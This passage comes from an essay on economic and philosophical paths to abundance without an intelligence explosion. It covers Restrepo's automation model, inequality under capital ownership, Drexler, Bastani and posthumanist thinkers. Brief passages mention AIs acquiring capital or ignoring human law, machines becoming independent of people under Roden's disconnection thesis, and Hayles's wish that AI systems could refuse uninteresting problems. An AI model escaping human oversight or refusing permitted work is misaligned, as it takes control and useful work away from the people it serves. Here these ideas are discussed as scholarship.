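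Jones thinks automating three quarters of a job can raise the wages of the people who do the rest, because their tasks become the weak link and so earn high returns. When AI can do the whole job, as it may for taxi drivers, wages fall. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes François Chollet as saying that AI can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision. If that changes for many jobs at once, today's figures on radiologists will be a poor guide to what happens next.

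### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether an economic singularity is approaching in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021. He reasoned that rapid improvement in computing could make growth accelerate without limit only if computing could easily replace other inputs. In that case, economic statistics should show signs well beforehand. Productivity growth should speed up, information technology should make up a rising share of the economy, and a growing share of national income should go to owners of capital instead of workers. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

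Jones and Tonetti's data allow a rough repeat of three of these tests. American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, without accelerating. Information technology's share of the economy has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 per cent since 1985, because falling prices have offset the enormous increase in the number of computers. Both results are what we would expect if computing is a poor substitute for other things. Capital's share of private business income did change, rising from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. Most of that rise came before firms made much use of modern AI, so it probably has other causes.

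The tests might give little warning. In the middle version of Jones and Tonetti's fast case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Capital's share of income stays at about 38 per cent while growth explodes, so anyone watching that figure alone would miss the acceleration. National statistics also describe an economy in which AI's abilities have had little time to spread, so they are more useful for showing that an acceleration has begun than for ruling one out in the next decade.

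### Fast change in one industry at a time

The economy as a whole can grow slowly while parts of it change very fast. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argues that a technology usually has little effect until it becomes useful enough to be worth buying. Productivity then rises very quickly in the places that adopt it, but only for a fairly short time. He cites research that found this pattern when industry electrified and when factories installed computer-controlled machines. He calls these bursts "little local Singularities" and doubts that steadily improving AI would raise GDP equally steadily.

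The economy as a whole can grow gradually even if each industry changes suddenly. Suppose that every industry doubles its output in a single year, but that they do so at different times, spread evenly over 35 years. The whole economy would then take 35 years to double, which is average growth of about 2 per cent a year, no faster than in the past century and a half.

The timing of the jumps therefore matters as much as their size. Electric motors and computers became useful to different industries at different times, but a general-purpose AI might become good enough for many industries almost at once. If the same doublings all took place within seven years, the economy would grow by more than 10 per cent a year.

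## If machines did all the necessary work, what would stay scarce?

Suppose AI eventually learns to do every task the economy depends on, whether in ten years or sixty. The machines would have to be very capable, but they would not have to improve themselves explosively. Companies could keep adding data centres and robots at a steady pace until nobody needed to work. Unlike ordinary growth, this route to plenty would leave few buyers for the labour that most people sell to get their share of what the economy produces.

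### Wages and output in Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages and growth. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work if it has enough compute, and that the amount of compute keeps growing without limit. People and computers can replace each other within each task:

work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

Here α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. It may be small for bookkeeping and enormous for therapy, but it is finite for every task. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up even for a missing "human touch", since few parents would refuse much better care for a sick child just because a machine provided it.

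Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not depend on. Producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, much like Jones's weak links. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature and hospitality, and he suspects that academic economics belongs there too.

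Machines eventually take over the bottleneck tasks. If only people did one of them, compute would expand everything around it while the task stayed the same size. Its price would rise until automating it was worth the compute. People might still do some bottleneck work alongside the machines, and they might be the only ones doing some supplementary work.

Output then becomes linear in compute and labour, which means that their contributions simply add up. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck:

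output = A × (compute + human work)

A is the output of one unit of compute, and the formula counts human work as the amount of compute needed to replace it. A worker whom five units of compute could replace earns the same as those five units. Today, by contrast, a better computer can raise its user's pay by making them more productive.

The table assumes that A is 1 and that all the human work in the economy is worth 10 units of compute.

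| Compute | Human work | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 10 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,010 | 10 | 0.1% |

Output rises 91-fold from the top row to the bottom, while wages stay the same. Labour's share of income collapses because all the extra goes to the owners of compute. If half the workers in the bottom row stopped working, output would fall by only 0.05 per cent, which is why Restrepo says we would not be missed.

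The outcome in the bottom row may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. By those figures, the computers are equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. Labour could therefore keep most of the income for some time after AI first became able to do every job. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and a machine might do a job with far less compute than a brain uses.

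### Who would gain and who would lose?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because any group of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If a competitive economy employs them elsewhere, their work must be worth at least as much there. He admits that the argument can fail if the zone would have to compete with machines for something scarce, such as land.

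Individual workers could still lose a lot. Pay falls once machines can do a whole job, as Jones also expects, and in Restrepo's model it falls to the cost of the compute that could do the work. Wages would not rise in supplementary work either. A hotel might keep its human staff for decades, but only while they cost less than the machines that could replace them.

How painful the change would be depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of job almost at once, while workers whose tasks can't yet be automated see large but temporary gains.

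Restrepo also lets AI do scientific research, and growth still does not explode. In the long run:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

As in Jones's equation for research, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 10 per cent a year, output grows by 15 per cent a year, which is extremely fast but steady. Restrepo gets this result by assuming that compute grows at a fixed rate and that α, the compute each task needs, eventually stops falling. If AI could build chip factories ever faster, or keep reducing α, the feedback that Ord analysed would return. The model shows that full automation without an explosion is coherent, which is all this route to plenty requires, but it does not show that an explosion is unlikely.

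### Three economists' objections

In *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept much of his framework but doubt several of its assumptions. They point out that no amount of compute can replace an athlete, because spectators care that a human is making the effort. They do not think this threatens growth, since an economy can keep expanding without more athletes.

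A more serious objection is that Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so that doubling compute and labour doubles output. That can't be right if production also needs materials that neither can make, such as rare earth minerals. Machines could search for substitutes or mine deposits that are too expensive today, but the model does not show that they would succeed.

Restrepo's equation also equates output with human welfare. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment. They may have enough of some goods and compete with one another for others. Some people also want satisfying work for its own sake, and full automation could take it away.

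They are less confident than Restrepo that workers would benefit. He compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already use machines and might lose from further automation. Wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI could also become powerful enough to change the rules, and then workers might not be paid even what their work is worth.

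Finally, compute may not keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware progress. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in language models between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. But algorithms have limits too, and if both kinds of progress slowed, more computing power would cost proportionally more. Firms might then keep employing people for decades in jobs that machines could technically do. This would delay what the bottom row of the table describes without making it impossible.

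### Drexler's factories

The engineer Eric Drexler has made two proposals for achieving plenty without a self-improving mind. One, described in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013), is to make things in factories that guide reactive molecules into place. Tiny devices would hold each molecule in position so that it bonds only where the design requires. Other machines would join the resulting parts into larger and larger components, until they had made something a person could use.

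Such factories could make goods cheaply because they would mainly need common raw materials, energy and a design. They could also make the parts for more factories, so competition would push prices down, as it does with Bowyer's self-copying printers. The publisher's description of Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013) describes a future in which solar arrays cost no more than cardboard. The factories would not need to be intelligent.

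Drexler introduced the basic idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described very small, mobile "assemblers". The popular version soon included swarms of tiny robots that might devour the planet, and many people doubted that the technology was possible. According to the review at FEE, an American free-market foundation, Drexler was avoiding the word "nanotechnology" by 2013 because hype and bureaucratic mismanagement had tainted it. His later design looks more like an ordinary factory, with machines fixed in place.

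Nobody has built one. In a January 2014 talk, Drexler compared the field to digital electronics in the 1950s, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014). GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found only a few small non-profits working explicitly on the idea and little academic interest in it. Related fields were active, such as DNA origami, the folding of DNA strands into chosen shapes, but the report did not count these as atomically precise manufacturing because they cannot make large objects to order.

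Drexler partly blames the slow progress on the way governments defined nanotechnology. According to The Space Review's summary of his account, the American research programme's broad definition caused so much confusion that engineers hardly worked on building such factories. The difficulty of the problem could also be the reason. This route to plenty depends on a technology that may never arrive, and computer models of molecular machines are much weaker evidence for it than a working machine would be.

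### AI as a set of services

Drexler also made a proposal about AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than one agent with its own long-term goals. Each service would do a particular task with a limited budget and then stop. One might design a bridge while another checked the design and a third estimated its cost. Developing new services would also be a service, so the collection could eventually cover any job that people wanted done.

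Drexler's proposal could bring everything that Restrepo's model predicts, because the model requires only that machines do the work, whether or not a single mind directs them. The change might still be fast, since services that do AI research could speed up the development of better services, as Drexler expected. He separated recursive improvement from the idea of a mind that rewrites itself, so his proposal answers fears of a single all-powerful machine better than it answers Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

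AI companies have since built something in between. They sell access to general models, and customers usually set the task and the budget, as Drexler imagined. But they now also compete to sell agents that work for hours with little supervision, because a customer who has to divide a project into small tasks is still doing part of the work. Whether AI stays a set of services therefore depends on what people buy and permit as well as on what is technically possible.

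### Bastani's luxury communism

Aaron Bastani, a British writer, combined several such technologies into a political programme that does not involve an intelligence explosion in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He expects robots and AI to replace human labour, and solar power to make energy almost free. Asteroids would supply minerals, gene editing would prevent inherited diseases, and fermentation would produce meat and milk without animals.

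Bastani's evidence is mostly a series of falling costs. Solar panels have become about 20 per cent cheaper each time the total number produced has doubled. After ten doublings at that rate, a panel costs about 11 per cent of its original price (0.8¹⁰). The price of gene sequencing has fallen even faster. The first human genome cost billions of dollars to sequence, and by the time he wrote, a laboratory could do it for about a thousand.

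Bastani thinks capitalism cannot function with costs this low. Firms could not profit from nearly free goods unless they kept them artificially scarce, as in the future Frase calls rentism. Bastani instead wants governments to provide free housing, transport, health care and education to everyone.

The cost curves are real, but they support less than he claims. A price that falls by a fifth with each doubling never reaches zero, and the doublings take longer once most buyers have what they need. A cheap solar panel still needs land, cables and somebody to install it, and these may not get cheaper as fast. The evidence for asteroid mining is much weaker, since nobody has yet done it commercially.

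Reviewers found other problems. Ville Kellokumpu wrote in *Society & Space* that Bastani paid too little attention to climate change and industry's dependence on fossil fuels. In *The Atlantic*, Annie Lowrey called Bastani's vision compelling but said that it gave capitalism too little credit for reducing poverty. Mark Featherstone complained that the book lacks a theory of power, so Bastani cannot explain how people would get from the present system to the new one. This last criticism is probably the most damaging, because if capitalism can keep cheap things scarce, as Bastani argues, then falling costs will not end scarcity without a political victory, and he does not explain how to win one.

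### Land, energy, compute and attention

Even if all these technologies worked, some things would still be scarce, such as land in the most desirable places. Land in general is plentiful. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calculate in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People pay most for land near other people, or for places with no substitute, such as the most beautiful beach in the world. Robots could build more flats in a crowded city, but they could not make room for everyone on that beach.

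Energy could be far more plentiful than today, but machines would use it too. If a data centre can earn a dollar from a unit of electricity, nobody will sell that unit to a household for ten cents. Electricity might therefore stay expensive for people with low incomes even if the world generated ten times as much. The same is true of compute, which never becomes free in Restrepo's model, however much there is, because each unit can always produce something valuable.

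Health may be easier to supply than space or energy. People can always use more space or energy, but a healthy person does not need ever more medicine. Once most diseases were treatable, keeping someone well might require only a steady amount of care.

Attention would stay scarce, because a day has only 24 hours. A person who listened to four-minute songs for 16 hours a day would hear about 4.4 million of them in 50 years, while machines could write that many in an afternoon. Attention from other people would be scarcer still. Every hour of it has to come from someone else, so people cannot, on average, receive more than they give, however rich everyone becomes. Some people may be happy with a machine's attention, but a poet who wants human readers will have to compete for them.

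### Hirsch and positional goods

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch divided the economy into a material part, where output can keep rising, and a positional part, where goods are scarce for social reasons or become worse when more people use them. He argued that competition for positional goods would intensify as people got richer, because they would have more money to spend on them. Keynes had drawn a similar line between absolute and relative needs, but he thought that people could meet their absolute needs and largely stop worrying.

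Suppose a thousand families want the hundred houses beside a lake, and the houses go to the highest bidders. If every family becomes ten times richer and bids the same share of its income as before, the price rises tenfold and the same hundred families get the houses, so growth hasn't helped the other 900 get one.

Hirsch thought that education often works the same way. A degree helps its holder get a good job when few other applicants have one. When they all have one, employers may ask for a second degree, and people study longer just to compete for the same jobs. He compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

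People could still compete for prestige in a post-scarcity world. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, which considers life after a singularity, predicts that old artefacts and land on Earth will become prestige goods. It suggests that owning more of them than others is unlikely to be a very harmful form of inequality.

Hirsch's theory is more worrying when a positional good controls access to something people need. A degree matters so much today because it leads to a wage. Full automation would remove much of the pressure to get one, because few people would need a job, but people would still compete for homes near friends and family. It would also make owning the machines a more important kind of position.

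### Trammell and Patel on inequality

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as owners accumulated capital, each unit earned less and workers became more valuable. But Trammell and Patel argue that once robots can replace workers, capital can keep accumulating without earning less per unit, and the share of income that goes to its owners will approach 100 per cent.

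Most people own very little capital. The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of those shares, while the poorest half own 1 per cent. Poorer people who have any wealth often have it in a house, which can't be used to make robots.

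Trammell and Patel think that the Gini coefficient for income could therefore reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63. The coefficient could keep rising if some families save more than others. If two equal fortunes grow by 10 per cent and 8 per cent a year, the first will be more than six times as large as the second after a century. People without capital would have no wages to help them catch up.

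Their remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital. Countries would have to agree on it, because otherwise owners would build their next robot factory wherever taxes were lowest. A tax on natural resources would be easier to collect, since nobody can move land abroad, but resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

### What the critics dispute

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will approach 100 per cent. For that to happen, either human labour must become worthless or capital must grow faster than labour indefinitely. Investors will keep adding machines only while the return covers the machines' loss in value and rewards them for waiting. AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly. If it loses 30 per cent of its value a year and investors want 3 per cent on top, each new machine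 has to earn at least 33 per cent a year, however many there already are. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income.

This is also an objection to Restrepo, who assumes that compute keeps growing and does not ask who would pay for it. But workers can take only limited comfort from it, because a world in which labour receives 20 per cent of income would still be very unequal if most people owned nothing.

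Albrecht adds that a tax on capital could hurt the workers it is meant to help. Suppose savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax. If the government takes half, machines have to earn 10 per cent before tax, so firms buy fewer of them and the remaining workers produce less and earn less. The more easily capital can move or shrink, the more of the tax workers pay. This is a good reason to be careful while wages still matter, but the revenue could more than make up for the lost wages if the government gave it to the workers. The objection also weakens as labour's share of income approaches zero.

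*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households with different skills and savings. When automation raises productivity in the model, total consumption rises, but low-skilled households with few assets consume less. A tax high enough to stop automation protects their wages but reduces total consumption by 15 per cent and the capital stock by 39 per cent. Those households would do better if they received a share of the gains from automation.

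In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz points out that a small tax would pay for material comfort in such a rich world. In the bottom row of the table above, a 1 per cent tax on income from compute would raise 100 units, ten times everyone's combined wages. He does not mind if somebody else owns a galaxy, as long as he has plenty himself. Patel does mind, and even Mowshowitz agrees that great wealth can be dangerous because it buys political power.

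Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Trammell and Patel assume that humans will still own the capital. AIs that invested better than people might end up owning it, and a superintelligence might ignore human property law. This problem is serious after an intelligence explosion, but less decisive if the machines are only as capable as skilled workers and people can still switch them off. Even then, people could lose control gradually.

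### Sharing the income or sharing the machines

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare ways of sharing the gains. They expect compute and robots to become the slowest-growing input to production, so that almost all income eventually goes to their owners. They conclude that only policies aimed at this kind of capital would reduce inequality for long. A government could tax it to pay everyone a basic income, or give everyone some of the capital itself, which they call universal basic capital. Restrepo similarly suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

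A basic income is simple to pay, but its recipients depend on every future government to keep paying it. Owning capital would give them more independence, and perhaps more political power. However, some would sell or spend their capital and could never earn enough to replace it. Trammell and Patel suggest that the law might have to limit how fast people can spend what they own.

Both policies are hardest to apply where people are poorest. Poor countries have been able to catch up by combining imported machines with cheap labour, and Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to disappear when machines no longer need workers. Growiec and colleagues note that if foreigners own the AI a country uses, its people lose that income just as they would if the AI kept it. If the government of such a country shared out all the capital its citizens own, they would still receive little.

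## What do posthumanist philosophers offer in place of the singularity?

The routes to plenty described so far would give people more without changing the people themselves much. Transhumanists expect people to change too, by upgrading their bodies or perhaps copying their minds into computers. Posthumanist philosophers agree that the traditional idea of the human being is breaking down, but they think transhumanists have kept the worst parts of it.

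Many posthumanist philosophers come from literary studies, feminism or the history of science, and they rarely discuss growth rates or computer chips. Their work mostly supports the claim that a future without a singularity would be better. Some of it also challenges the concept of mind that many accounts of the singularity rely on.

### Three assumptions about minds

Posthumanists seldom set out their objection as a formal argument, but it has a clear structure. They find three assumptions in the usual story of the singularity:

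1. A mind is a pattern of information, which could run on a computer as well as in a body.
2. Intelligence is a single quantity, so every mind has a place on one ladder.
3. Humans are on the highest rung so far, and the great event of the future will be something climbing past them.

Posthumanists argue that a mind depends on its body, so nobody can move it into a machine and leave it unchanged. They also argue that different bodies and surroundings produce different kinds of intelligence, so a machine could be far ahead of people in some ways and behind them in others, with no single moment of overtaking. In their view, people have always thought with the help of tools, companions and other species, so there has never been a separate human mind for machines to overtake. They conclude that people should prepare to share their lives with machines and other species, instead of hoping to escape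 from the body or expecting a successor to take over.

### Haraway's cyborg

A cyborg is a hybrid of organism and machine. The historian of science Donna Haraway (1991), in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, used the cyborg to argue that three boundaries had broken down. Language, tool use and social behaviour no longer convincingly separated humans from other animals. Machines had begun to run themselves in ways that only organisms once could. Electronics had become so small and widespread that the line between physical and non-physical things was unclear.

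Haraway presented her cyborg as an "ironic political myth" rather than a forecast that everyone would have implants. She thought a cyborg world could mean a final grid of military control over the planet, or a world in which people no longer feared their "joint kinship with animals and machines". She wanted readers to consider both possibilities, because they would miss some dangers and opportunities if they considered only one. She also pointed out that light, portable machines had caused great pain to workers in Detroit and Singapore, who could not move around the world as easily as signals.

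She distrusted stories that begin in innocence and end in apocalypse or salvation, as many accounts of the singularity do. She preferred the image of a salamander that loses a leg and grows another, perhaps oddly shaped, recovering without being reborn as something perfect.

In *Staying with the Trouble* (2016), Haraway called herself a "compost-ist" rather than a "posthumanist". The book ends with a story that follows five generations from 2025 to 2425. Each child has at least three parents, and some children receive genes from an endangered species, such as the monarch butterfly. Over the four centuries, people repair damaged places and the human population gradually falls to three billion, as in Vinge's Golden Age.

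### Hayles and the robot surgeon

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that removes a patient's brain layer by layer, transferring the information in each layer to a computer. The patient then wakes inside the computer with the same consciousness as before. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar Katherine Hayles called this a roboticist's dream that struck her as a nightmare. She asked how someone so intelligent could believe that a mind would stay the same in an entirely different medium.

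Hayles traced the belief to the 1940s, when Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information separately from whatever carries it. In Shannon's theory, a message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. The result of a fair coin toss has a probability of one half, so it carries one bit whether it is sent by telephone or by flag. Engineers needed a measure that works for any channel. But this measure leaves out what the message means and what the channel is made of, so it can't show that a mind would survive a change of material. Hayles thought later writers had turned a useful simplification into a theory of what people are.

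In her own account, the body carries a long evolutionary history that affects thought at every level. Machines do not share that history, so even very intelligent ones will think differently from people. She also argued that human thinking extends beyond the individual. Her best example comes from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on large ships. When a navy vessel's steering system failed, the crew had to work out the ship's position with charts and pocket calculators. They settled into an efficient division of the work before any of them understood what it was.

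Hayles hoped for people who use information technology gladly, accept that they will die, and remember that they depend on a complicated material world. Her nightmare was a culture of posthumans who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories". She also did not want to restore the older idea of a self-contained person who owns himself and controls nature. She thought Moravec had kept this idea of the person and merely added immortality.

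### Braidotti, Ferrando and transhumanism

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti begins *The Posthuman* (2013) with the humanist ideal that Leonardo da Vinci drew as the Vitruvian Man, a perfectly proportioned male body inside a circle and a square. She argues that Europeans used this figure as the standard for all humanity, and so treated women, colonised peoples and other species as lesser beings. She replaces this ideal with *zoe*, a Greek word for the life that humans share with animals and plants. In her view, people should see themselves as part of this larger community, take responsibility for it, and accept death as part of life.

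Braidotti does not think that blurred boundaries are good in themselves. Companies that patent seeds and sell genetic data also ignore the line between humans and other living things, because they can make money from both. She condemns this trade, but her ethics gives less help when members of the community have opposed interests. For example, a parent whose child might catch malaria cannot rely on a commitment to all life to decide what to do about the mosquitoes.

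Francesca Ferrando described the differences between the two movements in a 2013 article for the journal *Existenz* and in *Philosophical Posthumanism* (2019). The table lists the main ones.

| | Transhumanism | Posthumanism |
|---|---|---|
| **What needs to change** | Ageing, disease and the limits of the human brain | The habit of ranking people and species against one human ideal |
| **Intellectual background** | The Enlightenment's trust in reason and progress | Feminist, postcolonial and postmodern criticism of that tradition |
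| **Role of technology** | The main means of improving human beings | One of many influences that have always formed human beings |
| **When people become posthuman** | In the future, if they change enough | Already, once they stop seeing themselves as separate and supreme |

The scholar Cary Wolfe made a similar distinction when he criticised Nick Bostrom, who has written on both transhumanism and superintelligence. According to *Are Human Enhancement and AI Incompatible?*, Wolfe thought Bostrom still pictured the human being as a rational, independent individual whose mind is separate from the body. On this view, transhumanists want to improve almost everything about people but keep this idea of what a person is.

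### Hayles on bacteria and AI

Hayles (2025) turned to the assumption of a single ladder in *Bacteria to AI*, a quarter of a century after her first book on the subject. She told Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, that all living things have some cognitive abilities, because they must take in information, interpret it and act on it to survive. Most do this without being conscious. Even in people, consciousness is a small part of cognition, and faster nonconscious processes handle tasks such as sitting in a chair or lifting a fork.

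Bacteria can store pieces of DNA from viruses that attack them and later use them to recognise and destroy the same viruses. Scientists adapted this defence into the gene-editing method CRISPR, which doctors now use to treat sickle cell disease. As Catherine Bowden explains in a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, Hayles regards gene editing as joint work by people and bacteria, which neither could have done alone. She also describes people and AI systems as parts of "cognitive assemblages", in which no member makes all the decisions.

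This broad definition makes it easier to notice what people owe to other organisms, but it does not measure differences in ability. A bacterium can recognise a virus, for example, but it cannot design a gene therapy. Hayles told Damiani that the human body contains about ten times as many nonhuman cells as human ones, but Sender, Fuchs and Milo estimated in 2016 that the numbers are roughly equal. Her point that people cannot live without their bacteria still holds with the corrected figure.

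Hayles also accepts that individuals exist. When Anna Karenina throws herself in front of a train, all her bacteria die with her, so the decision must have been hers and not theirs.

Hayles's book recommends that humans act as guardians of all cognitive beings, "biological as well as technical", according to a review by Larsen (2026). This gives people a special position again, though as a duty rather than a privilege. Hayles can defend it on practical grounds, because no other species could organise a worldwide response to the climate crisis, but it would be harder to defend if AI became better at this than people. Hayles would also let AI systems refuse problems that do not interest them, but wants regulation to protect human safety. These aims could easily conflict, since a system that is freer to choose its work is harder to regulate. Larsen found the ending too abrupt and wanted to know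 how people could combine so many points of view.

### Could posthumans arrive gradually?

The British philosopher David Roden takes the possibility of successors to humanity more seriously. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he defends "speculative posthumanism", the claim that technology could turn some descendants of present-day humans into beings that are no longer human. He says only that this is possible, without predicting or recommending it.

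Roden does not define humans by a list of essential traits. He begins instead with the "Wide Human", a system that includes biological humans along with the tools, institutions and domestic animals that serve purposes within it. His disconnection thesis says that something is posthuman if it meets two conditions:

1. It descends from the Wide Human, either biologically or because members of that system made it.
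2. Technical change has enabled it to leave the system and act for its own purposes, or it descends from something that left in this way.

The definition does not mention superior intelligence. A brilliant medical AI that did what hospitals asked would still belong to the Wide Human, while a colony of fairly stupid robots that mined its own materials, repaired itself and ignored people would not.

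The definition doesn't mention speed either, so posthumans could emerge over centuries. Biological species usually form gradually too, and no mother gives birth to a child of a different species. But independence may arrive more suddenly than the changes that lead to it. Suppose a group of machines needs people for a hundred essential services and learns to provide one of these for itself each year. It can't survive alone until the hundredth year, because the last service is a weak link, like those that hold back an economy.

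Nancy Kress's novella *Beggars in Spain* describes a biological version of this process, and Hayles discusses it in a later essay, Metanexus' *H-*. Parents pay for a genetic change that frees their children from the need to sleep, giving them about eight more waking hours a day. The Sleepless, as these children are called, learn faster than their classmates and turn out to age very slowly. Other people resent them, and some of the Sleepless want to withdraw and form their own society. Each step in the story is an ordinary decision by a family or a government, and no machine improves itself. If the Sleepless left and no longer needed anyone else, they might count as posthuman by Roden's definition.

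Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, also describe the change as continuous. They think intelligence has been moving beyond the limits of biology since people began to make tools about 2.5 million years ago, a process they call an "intelligence expansion". However, they define the term to include sudden explosions as well as slow growth, so we cannot infer from it which to expect. They expect the process to bring abundance if people avoid disaster.

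Roden keeps one part of Vinge's idea, the limit on foresight. He argues that people may be unable to know what posthumans would be like, or whether they would be good, without making or becoming them. Slow change would let people stop if they disliked the results, but it would help less if the important results appeared only after posthumans no longer depended on humans at all.

### Danaher's two utopias

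John Danaher, a philosopher who teaches law in Ireland, describes two futures that people could reach gradually. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that people should welcome machines that take their jobs, because work is bad for most people and is getting worse. But he fears that machines will also take over scientific discovery, moral problem-solving and everyday choices, leaving people as spectators. Humans have flourished by solving problems with their brains, in what he calls the "cognitive niche". When machines solve those problems better, people can either try to keep up or find something else to do.

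In the cyborg utopia, people keep up by joining themselves to machines, through brain implants for example. Danaher sees real attractions in this. People would remain in charge of their world, and they could build on values that they already hold. But he gives several reasons for doubt:

- Upgraded workers could keep competing for jobs, so the cyborg utopia might prolong the working life that automation was supposed to end.
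- People would depend on whoever made and maintained the devices in their bodies.
- The most ambitious upgrades may be impossible or a very long way off.
- Deep changes to the brain and body could disturb the values that the project was meant to preserve.

Danaher therefore prefers the virtual utopia, in which people leave the cognitive niche to machines and devote themselves to activities whose results do not matter for survival. A chess club or a village play would count, as no headset is required. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to hit it with a club. This takes real skill, even though nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, and a machine that played better would not spoil the game.

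The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug themselves into a machine that gave them any experience they liked. Many say they would not, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. Danaher replies that players in his utopia do act, with real companions, and know that they are playing. He also borrows Nozick's idea of a society in which people can found, join and leave many different communities, so nobody has to accept one person's vision of a good life.

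A world of games would ease the competition for positional goods, because each game has its own champions and people can always invent another. It would not pay for anyone's food, so people would still need one of the ways of sharing income discussed in the previous section. It would also leave serious decisions to machines or their owners. After two generations of this, people might no longer understand those decisions well enough to object. Danaher accepts that people would lose something by giving up serious work on the world's problems, but he thinks they could still live well.

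### Does the critique make an explosion less likely?

Hayles's argument is a serious objection to mind uploading, but not to recursive self-improvement. Moravec's robot surgeon scenario depends on a mind being able to leave its body. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only machines that are very good at designing machines, and these don't have to start as copies of a human brain, just as the AI systems that now write most of Anthropic's code did not.

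Her argument against a single ladder of intelligence is a little more persuasive. It casts doubt on forecasts in which a machine that excels at research soon excels at everything else. But an explosion could occur in one ability. A system with no understanding of grief might still invent better training methods, which might then improve its successors.

The idea that thinking extends beyond the individual could even make large advances by machines easier to accept. The philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and concluded that computers do not understand either. Hutchins replied that the whole room knows Chinese, although Searle does not. Hayles approved of this reply, which lets a system know things that no human inside it knows. She also wrote in 1999 that machines might make some sophisticated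 judgements more accurately than people. So the posthumanist critique may show that writers have described the singularity badly, but it gives no reason to expect machine capability to level off.

### How transhumanists reply

Moravec answered the charge that he ignored the body. The blog post *Everybody has No Body* (2009) explains that he rejected the view that a person survives only if the same bodily material does. He thought a person is a pattern, and in *Mind Children* he included the processes of both body and head in that pattern. He called the rest "mere jelly". If the body matters to thought, an engineer could try to simulate the body too. This is a good reply to the claim that uploading is incoherent, but it leaves open whether anyone could copy so much detail, and whether the copy would be the same person or a new one with the same memories.

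Many transhumanist aims do not involve uploading. A drug that prevents dementia, for example, would keep people in their bodies for longer. Hayles conceded in her Metanexus essay that not all versions of transhumanism rest on the assumption she had attacked. She instead criticized transhumanists for promising benefits to individuals while saying little about who will have access to them, or how longer lives would affect population and resources. Some write as if scarcity were temporary and would resolve itself.

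She supported this criticism with science fiction, including Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, in which copied minds find their condition unbearable and try to kill themselves within fifteen minutes. A reply published by IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, agreed that novelists can help people imagine the effects of new technology, but said that treating their stories as critiques of transhumanism went too far. The reply is right that a fictional suicide is no evidence about real uploaded minds. But the problem of access doesn't depend on fiction, because many people already lack medicines that others take for granted. Transhumanists could address this problem by supporting public provision, as some do.

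### Does posthumanism predict anything?

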